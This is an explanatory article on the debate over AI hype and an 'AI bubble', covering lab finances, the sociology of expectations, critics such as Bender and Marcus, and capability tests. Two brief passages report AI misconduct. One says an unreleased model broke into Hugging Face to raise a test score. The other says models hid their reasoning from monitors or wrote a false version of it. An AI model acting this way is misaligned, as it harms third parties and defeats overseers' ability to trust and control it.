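# AI hype and the "AI bubble": the skeptics, their arguments and the replies

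## What is the argument about AI hype about?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video on request. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and people have argued ever since about whether it is as valuable as its makers, investors and admirers say. Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and help to attract money, attention or policy. A skeptic thinks at least one major claim for generative AI is exaggerated. Enthusiasts expect it to have very large effects soon, which some of them welcome and others fear. The term "AI bubble" refers more narrowly to asset prices, which in a bubble are far higher than the assets' future earnings can justify.

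### Who builds AI, and who pays for it

Most of the products in dispute run on large language models. To make one, a developer trains a network of adjustable numbers on vast quantities of text, repeatedly changing the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment. Further training, on problems that a computer can mark and on people's ratings of answers, produces a model that follows instructions and can work through a problem at length. Developers now also sell the models as agents, which carry out a customer's task over many steps by running programs or operating a website.

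The companies that build the most capable models are called frontier labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees) are the best known. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them and publish most of their models for anyone to run.

Labs need far more computing than most of them own. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips, and the chips sit in data centers owned largely by hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet that run very large data centers and rent out the computing. Anthropic has signed huge agreements with several of them, and its models run on their machines, as Kahn explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet both sell computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it, as Ehsan notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue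 Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Google also builds its own frontier models.

The size of companies' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets (here mainly data centers and chips), has drawn economists and central bankers into the argument. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. Much of the money therefore has to earn its return fairly quickly.

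That return must eventually come from customers. Businesses mostly pay by the amount they use, and individuals pay a monthly subscription. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 80 percent of it from businesses paying by use, according to Kahn. Many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. A lab can therefore earn a good margin on its current models and still need investors and lenders to fund the next ones. OpenAI, which now also sells advertising, expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report in *The Information* that Forlini cites in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

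Reports on these businesses rely heavily on annualized revenue, or run rate, which is easy to misread. It is the revenue of a recent month or quarter, sometimes of a single day, scaled up to a year. Companies have no standard method for calculating it. Ehsan reports that Anthropic multiplies the usage fees of the latest 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, which came to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure, but *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar mixture of subscription income and projected usage.

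Revenue already earned can be much smaller. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding the first half of the year brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion. Both figures are accurate, but the $81 billion reflects the current pace of a company whose revenue grew by about 47 percent in one quarter. It will match a full year's revenue only if customers keep buying at least as much as they did in October.

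### Five claims that the debate runs together

Someone who says that AI will live up to expectations may be making any of five claims:

1. The models are capable and still improving. Tests bear on this, and so does the models' record on real problems.
2. People and firms that use them get more done. The evidence comes from comparing workers with and without AI, and from firms' own results.
3. The whole economy changes. If so, the change should eventually appear in national figures for output, productivity and employment.
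4. Society is better off. This depends on who gains and who loses, on harms that carry no price, and on what one thinks a good society is.
5. Investors will get their money back. Future profits decide this, measured against the price that investors paid.

Evidence about one claim in the debate is often of little use in judging another. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, covered in Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. A skeptic can fairly cite that result against vendors' promises to businesses. But it is little help in judging what the models can do, because a firm may use a capable tool badly, and a survey of savings misses gains in output.

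The gains from AI can also go to customers instead of investors. According to the company filing that Nolan describes, price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and its customers kept that money. If competition keeps pushing prices down, AI could be very good for its users while its shareholders do badly. Investors can also do well from a product that harms its buyers, as tobacco investors have for generations.

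The internet transformed commerce, but most dot-com shareholders lost money. An observer in 1999 could have predicted both without contradiction. Stringham (2026), a consultant who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, takes much the same view of AI in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, a record net 38 percent of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI. Stringham thinks investors are right to question the spending, but denies that the figure means AI is worthless. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that he believed there was an AI bubble.

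Both sides can cite the same company results. Revenue at Google's cloud division more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which is good evidence that customers want the computing. But *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13 percent in a day because the group's total revenue and earnings missed expectations. Part of the reason was slower growth in search, an older source of profit that investors fear AI is reducing, so the technology's popularity with users could hurt Alphabet even though it is one of the largest investors in AI.

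### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, the successor to the models behind the first ChatGPT.
- Mid-2024: Nvidia becomes the world's most valuable company.
- January 2025: Nvidia loses about $600 billion of market value in a day after DeepSeek demonstrates a cheaper rival model.
- October 2025: The Bank of England warns of a possible market correction if AI falls short of expectations.
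- February 2026: The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, publishes a study in which about nine firms in ten report no effect from AI on productivity.
- June 2026: Anthropic files to go public just as, in the words of Axios, corporate America enters its "AI sticker shock phase".
- July 2026: South Korea's main share index completes a fall of 44 percent in 40 days, with makers of memory chips in the lead.
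- October 2026: Anthropic's prospectus puts its finances on full display for the first time, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).
- November 2026: Anthropic raises $81 billion in what Landymore calls the biggest initial public offering of all time.
- December 2026: *The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue has barely moved in two months.

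### What people mean by "overhyped"

*Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the European think tank CFG, draws on published literature and interviews with colleagues and outside experts. It found that the term "AI hype" has no shared meaning. Some interviewees meant that the valuations of certain start-ups had outrun their profits, or that investment in infrastructure had outrun revenue. Others were thinking of organizations that put an AI label on work in which AI plays little part. Still others meant predictions about when AI will gain new abilities, or about the risks and benefits that would follow.

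The scholarly definitions that CFG collected also disagree. One counts as hype any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support, so a well-supported claim cannot be hype. Another, which the scholar Powers proposed in 2012, describes hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion". Under this definition, a claim can be both hyped and true, so pointing to the intense excitement around AI does not show that any particular claim is false.

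Skeptics who call AI overhyped are usually disputing vendors' promises. They may mean that a model with excellent test scores still makes mistakes no competent employee would make, or that firms have bought licenses and got little work out of them. Investors who use the word more often mean that revenue will never cover the industry's spending. Some critics who accept that the products work also call AI overhyped because they object to its effects on jobs, schools or public debate, although the word doesn't fit that objection well.

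Many AI enthusiasts also call particular start-ups, products or share prices overhyped, while holding that the technology's long-run effects are, if anything, underrated. When they argue that AI is not overhyped, they tend to point to how fast the models improve. This is a good answer to doubts about the models' abilities, but at best the start of an answer to doubts about whether a data center will pay for itself.

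The December news about OpenAI is a fair test of how useful the word "hype" is. According to the *Journal*'s anonymous sources, as summarized by Forlini, OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20 percent below the company's internal expectations. This is bad news for OpenAI's investors, even allowing for the anonymous sourcing and the informal measure, and a reader could easily take it as proof that AI is overhyped.

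OpenAI's two flat months are much weaker evidence that demand for AI is failing, because its customers can switch to competitors. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about 14 percent in October, and Google's latest model has been gaining market share. The flat months are even weaker evidence about what AI can do. Early testers disliked parts of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, but one who recommended a rival for coding also highly praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. Two flat months at one company have almost no bearing on whether the wider economy or society gains from AI.

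## How does AI hype arise, and whom does it serve?

Sociologists were studying inflated claims about new technology roughly twenty years before ChatGPT appeared. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how people use talk about the future to get things done now. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a product has proved its worth, because investors and officials then have little else to judge it by.

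### How promises turn into obligations

The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how hype usually develops. A researcher or company promises that a technology will do something valuable. In van Lente's words, such a promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions", and money and allies follow. Whoever took the money must then show progress towards the promise. Rivals who doubt the promise often join in anyway, because they would lose more by missing out than by making a failed investment. Their arrival makes the promise look more credible, which attracts more money. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) therefore treats expectations as one of the forces that determine which technologies get built.

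AI companies fit this pattern well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that before its share sale, Anthropic spoke of a total addressable market (all the revenue it could conceivably compete for) of $30 trillion. That is close to the annual output of the American economy. The company's huge computing contracts are the matching obligation.

Hyped promises can still come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. The forecast held for decades, partly because chipmakers planned their work around it. Brown and Michael studied a promise that failed, xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. People hoped it would provide a convenient supply of organs, but patients' bodies rejected the tissue and there were fears of diseases that jump between species.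 The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, holds that early hype is often far out of proportion to what follows.

People tend to revise their memories of their expectations to fit what happened. According to Brown and Michael, promoters need to inflate a field's promise but may later need to restrain the hype before it damages reputations and investments.

### Gartner's hype cycle

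The best-known picture of this process comes from Gartner, an American research and consulting firm that has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. The chart plots expectations over time in five stages. A breakthrough triggers interest, which climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then drops into a "trough of disillusionment". A "slope of enlightenment" follows as users learn what the technology is good for, and then comes a "plateau of productivity".

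*Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, placed AI near the peak of the hype cycle in January 2026 and advised public bodies against buying too early. That advice is sensible when a vendor has poor evidence, but the hype cycle is a weak reason for it, because many technologies never follow the curve. *The Economist* traced a range of technologies in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole cycle. Many others spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found dozens of technologies that appeared in only one year.

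The chart also has no unit for expectations, so an observer can identify the peak only after it has passed. Coyne said the gap between AI's supposed and actual abilities was at its widest. The models have improved a great deal since then, and such improvement can close the gap even if expectations don't fall.

### AI washing

A crude way to profit from AI hype is AI washing, which means overstating the part AI plays in a product or business. The term is modeled on "greenwashing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed its first penalties for AI washing, on two investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that it used machine learning on their data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability, and the firm paid $225,000 to settle.

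Investors sometimes bid up a company's shares for announcing a move into AI before it has any AI business. When the shoe company Allbirds made such an announcement in April 2026, its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. Allbirds did follow through, selling its shoe business and renaming itself Smartbird, but investors had almost nothing to judge the plan by when they bought the shares. During 2026, journalists also began to use "AI washing" to describe employers blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

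The SEC could win its case against Delphia because it could check whether the software Delphia claimed to have existed. It has no comparable test for a company that sells a working product but exaggerates what the next version will do, and most of the dispute over AI hype is about such claims.

### "The AI Con"

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go much further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They object to the term "AI" itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

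1. "AI" does not name one technology. Sellers use it for chatbots, image generators, hiring filters and much else that has little in common.
2. The term was promotional from the start. The computer scientist John McCarthy and colleagues used it in 1955 in a proposal asking for money for a summer workshop.
3. Language models produce likely sequences of words. Readers supply the meaning, and because fluent text normally comes from a person, they imagine a mind behind it.
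4. The word "intelligence" encourages that mistake, so buyers credit the products with understanding and judgment that they lack.
5. The mistake is profitable for vendors and their investors, and for employers who want a reason to cut or cheapen jobs.

Bender and Hanna conclude that "AI" works as a marketing term for those who sell it. They prefer to talk about automation and to ask what each system automates and who gains. Coyne also calls AI a "shiny marketing term" and warns that many claims about current products are really about future ones.

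The points about the term's vagueness and history are largely right, but they prove little. "Medicine" also covers both good and useless products, and scientists have long chosen attractive names when asking for money. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the products lack the abilities people see in them. That claim was easier to defend when the evidence was mostly fluent conversation. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A computer checked the proof, so its validity doesn't depend on people reading meaning into the output. Coyne cites a 2018 article for the claim that machine learning does poorly at nuanced judgment.

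Bender and Hanna can answer that success in mathematics does not make a hiring filter fair or a chatbot's medical advice sound, and they are right. Who gains is just as pressing a question if the products work, but it is then a question about power and money, and "con" is no longer the right word.

### Criti-hype

Critics can spread hype as well. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued this in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, and called it criti-hype. Such critics accept a company's claim that its technology will bring extraordinary change, but predict dangers instead of benefits. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, passes on an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things, so anyone who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control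 ray" is repeating his sales pitch.

Vinsel thinks academics have their own incentives to do this, since dramatic futures attract grants and audiences. As a result, duller problems that already exist get less attention. Vice interviewed Vinsel for a 2023 podcast that extended the idea to AI. The podcast introduced tales of technological ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

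Vinsel's argument is a useful check on lazy criticism, but it applies only when the vendor's claim is inflated. A critic who repeats a true claim about a dangerous product is not hyping anything. One therefore has to know what the technology can do before calling a warning criti-hype.

### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

AI companies issue many of the most alarming warnings about AI themselves, and skeptics have good reasons to be suspicious. A warning that a product could threaten humanity implies that it is very powerful, and powerful products are worth a lot of money. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, citing the risk of misuse. It released the full model nine months later without any disaster, and many researchers concluded that OpenAI had been seeking publicity.

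Warnings can also lead to rules that favor large companies because small rivals can't afford to comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12, 2026 calling for slower development. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* observed that an earlier Amodei essay proposed modest rules that did not match the dangers it described.

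Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has kept warning of the risks even when this "gets us accused of hype". Amodei's proposals are stronger this time, and include outside evaluators with the same access as employees, regulation of the whole industry, and coordination between governments. Amodei fears that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

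In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Also in July, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary.

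Rivals endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists Elon Musk of SpaceX (which sells computing to Anthropic), Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

OpenAI's delay of its share sale is better evidence of sincerity than endorsements are, because putting off a sale can lose a company a great deal of money. The delay is not conclusive, since a company burning so much cash could have other reasons to keep its accounts private. David Sacks, a former Trump official, said the labs should slow down without waiting for the government or admit to "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security,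 but so far no lab has announced a general halt, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

#### How investors reacted

Most AI stocks that depend on rapid construction fell when markets opened on Monday, September 14. If talk of danger were good advertising, they should have risen. Nvidia lost more than 3 percent that morning and an index of chip companies almost 6 percent, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, fell 10 percent in Japan, according to Sunil (2026) in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*.

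Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, however. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on the data centers they already had. Investors seem to have treated the warnings as news about construction spending rather than as a sign that AI was worth more than they had thought. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, evidently didn't think the warnings would help sales either. At a conference the next day, he urged the industry to "run as fast as you can" (the *Guardian*, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

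One day's prices are rough evidence, though. Oil was rising and traders expected interest rates to rise that week, and the broad S&P 500 index lost only 0.48 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). More importantly, Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the day's prices did not show how investors valued the companies accused of advertising. Anthropic's record share sale two months later shows that the warning did not scare buyers away, but nobody can tell whether it attracted any.

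#### What employees fear

Warnings from staff are harder to explain as marketing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think engineers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with the risks, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

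No marketing department would choose that message, least of all in the week after Anthropic's shares began trading. A model that a company is afraid to release also brings in no subscriptions. Mills's report is therefore strong evidence that people inside the labs sincerely fear the technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar split between staff and management in a 1990 study of missile guidance. He found that the people who build a technology are often less sure of it than the managers and promoters one step away.

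Mills's sources can be sincere and still be wrong. They are anonymous, and we don't know how many of their colleagues agree with them. Many lab employees also own shares, which may well rise in value on reports of astonishing secret models. Outsiders can confirm part of the story, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the attack on Hugging Face both came from unreleased models, but the failures of control in internal tests are much harder for them to check.

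### A worked case: "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted an essay on X that was both a warning and a sales pitch. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, and invests in other AI companies. The post had 73 million views within two days, though QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls that count "not-always-reliable". Later reports put the figure above 80 million. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but few essays about AI have reached so many people.

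In an abridged version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compares the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyday life. Shumer reports no longer doing the technical part of the job, but describing an app to the AI, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished work. Shumer writes that the debate over whether progress has hit a wall "is over", and predicts similar changes in law, finance, medicine and other office work within one to five years. AI could be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026, according to Shumer, though the economy will take longer to feel it. Shumer advises readers to pay $20 a month for the best models and practice with them for an hour a day.

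The writer Ed Zitron, a prominent skeptic, accepted that models can test software and fix some bugs, but objected to the essay's suggestion that they do so unaided and without error. In *Forbes*, Paulo Carvao complained that the essay presented paid subscriptions as insurance against becoming obsolete. The *Guardian* recalled that Shumer had once wrongly announced a model as the world's "top open-source model".

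Chilson and Frazier (2026), both affiliated with the Abundance Institute, had nearly the opposite complaint in *Something big is happening in AI*. They agreed that AI can do complex work at record speed, but thought the comparison with a pandemic would scare people away from a tool that anyone can use. They also worried that public fear would push legislators to restrict AI. Shumer later said he had not meant to frighten anyone.

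Ten months later, Shumer's claim about technical progress looks right. Besides the Riemann proof, Mills mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Anyone who dismissed the essay because Shumer had something to sell would have missed this.

Shumer was much less reliable on how smoothly the new abilities would carry over into ordinary work. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. Nine months later, early testers were still finding faults in GPT-6.2, and many of the companies in Bain's survey had saved little money with AI. Neither fact refutes his longer forecast about office jobs, which runs to early 2031.

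## Are AI models as capable as their makers say?

Bender and Hanna's case against the term "AI" and Shumer's advice to readers both depend on what the models can do. Some technical skeptics argue that language models cannot do certain things at all, such as reason through an unfamiliar problem. Others, and sometimes the same people, argue that nobody can rely on the models to do these things, because a model that solves a hard problem may then fail at an easier one. A single clear success refutes the first claim, but judging the second requires measuring error rates, since one success or one mistake is little evidence of how reliable a model is.

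### Gary Marcus on generalization

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made much the same technical argument since 1998. He argues that because neural networks learn by adjusting to examples, they will do well on cases close to those examples and badly on cases further away, even where a person would see that one rule covers them all. In an early demonstration, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When given odd numbers, the network got the last digit wrong, because it had learned that the last digit is always 0 instead of learning to copy whatever it was given.

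A conventional program avoids this mistake because its programmer writes the rule with a variable: whatever x is, return x. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus argues that AI needs this kind of machinery, known as symbol manipulation, alongside neural networks. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus defend it against the view that "scaling is all you need", meaning that larger networks, more data and more computing will be enough.

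Anyone can test this argument. If it is right, models that solve small versions of a puzzle should fail on larger ones, and hallucinations (fluent but false statements) should persist from one generation of models to the next. Each increase in scale should also improve models less than the last, until developers add symbolic tools.

### "Stochastic parrots"

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), well before *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the words themselves) cannot learn what the words mean. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon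 out of some sticks, the octopus cannot work out any useful advice, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other dangers of ever larger models, including the energy needed to train them and the prejudices in web text.

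The parrot argument, read as a prediction about behavior, implies that a model should fail whenever the right answer depends on meaning and isn't already in its training text. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 along these lines, and it could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals". Many people instead read the argument as a definition. If understanding requires contact with the world, a model without it doesn't understand anything, however good its answers are. That position is defensible, but it is no reason to expect wrong answers.

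Developers now also train models on problems that a computer can mark, such as writing code that has to pass a test. This training supplies much of what was missing in another of Bender and Koller's examples, in which a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller may be right about learning from form alone, but the models now on sale learn from more than that.

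### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published what many skeptics took as proof. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Standard mathematics tests may leak into training data, so the team used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the basic rules:

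- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents over a river in a small boat. No actor may be with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
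- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The team analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models, but at medium difficulty the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. For reasoning models, the collapse began at seven or eight disks in Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and at only 11 in River Crossing.

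The length of the puzzles could not explain all of these results. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the 31 moves of a five-disk Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the reason is that the web has few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which is the kind of explanation Marcus would give.

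Marcus welcomed the paper in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, which appeared in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond their training data, but conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

#### The replies

The best-known reply to the Apple paper came from Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the Apple team had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also calculated that the full list of moves for more than 12 or 13 Tower of Hanoi disks would not fit into the output Apple allowed. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they did very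 well, though he ran few trials.

Apple's team dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks but held to the main result, because the collapse came at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255. In a revised reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse starts well short of the output limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. Stopping early may explain some unfinished lists of moves, but it doesn't explain an illegal move 40 steps in.

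A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable cases, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that these crossings require a bigger boat, which makes them a different kind of puzzle.

The two sides also disagreed about tools. The Apple team thought letting a model write a program would be like letting a student use software in an integration exam. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called the programs "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", since code is symbolic. He later dismissed Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden joke written by AI, but its point about the boat was correct.

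### Small errors in long tasks

Much of the later research suggests that the models were making small mistakes that added up. If a model gets 99.5 percent of moves right and its errors are independent, it will solve the puzzle with five disks 86 percent of the time, with eight disks 28 percent of the time, and with ten disks less than 1 percent of the time. A steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves that could go wrong.

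Real errors are not independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that multiplying the odds fits the data poorly. In their account, a model gives slightly too much or too little attention to each item in a long text, and these slips build up until they cause a wrong answer. Besides the length of the task, their formula needs only two numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong answers. Over about 200,000 prompts, it matched the results well in most of eight kinds of task and failed completely in one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models also fail because they build on their own earlier mistakes, and estimates that something like this occurs in 20 to 48 percent of failures on three tests of agents.

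If small errors are the problem, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked for each move in a fresh request that showed only the current position, and repeated the request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, k. If a model is right with probability p and has only one likely wrong answer, the correct move wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, a lead of ten votes would cut errors to about one in 3.5 billion steps. The system made no mistakes, using fairly small models without special reasoning training. However, the researchers had divided up the task themselves.

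Voting can also lock in a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that most steps in Checker Jumping were easy, but models got a few wrong more than half the time, so taking the majority of repeated answers confirmed the error. Letting the model look eight moves ahead at those points largely solved the problem. With the winning strategy in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved puzzles with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves, in 80 percent of runs. The models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves.

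#### Newer models on the puzzles

Models released since Apple's experiment get further without such help, but they still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Those two held up on River Crossing where weaker models often failed, and GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles at all six levels of difficulty. Every model failed the hardest puzzle about measuring water with jugs. Utsho and colleagues argue that if models were really reasoning, their performance would decline gradually, so a sudden drop points to shallow pattern matching. But in their own formula, a steady error rate also produces a sharp drop, which undermines this argument.

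Recent models also have less trouble with the puzzles, even in unfamiliar forms. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that recent Gemini models succeeded on Blocks World, and it includes a version without blocks or gravity so that memorized stacking tricks would not help. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that an open OpenAI model carried out a standard data-scrambling procedure using 196 tool calls, each dependent on the one before. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in order and copy every intermediate value exactly.

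Language models can therefore carry out a long exact procedure, but an unaided model may still go wrong at an unpredictable point. The known remedies need extra computing or someone to design the checks.

### Tests and theorems in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in late March 2026, comes closer to Marcus's main concern because it tests how models cope with the unfamiliar. It puts an AI agent into simple turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. At least two people without special training had solved each game. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it with confidence.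 GPT-5.5 found the right idea more often but didn't stick to it, and in a game about mirror images it moved on to comparisons with Tetris and Pong.

By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap shows how much a score depends on the software around the model. Labs can also practice on similar games once a test is public. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 70 percent in eight months is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

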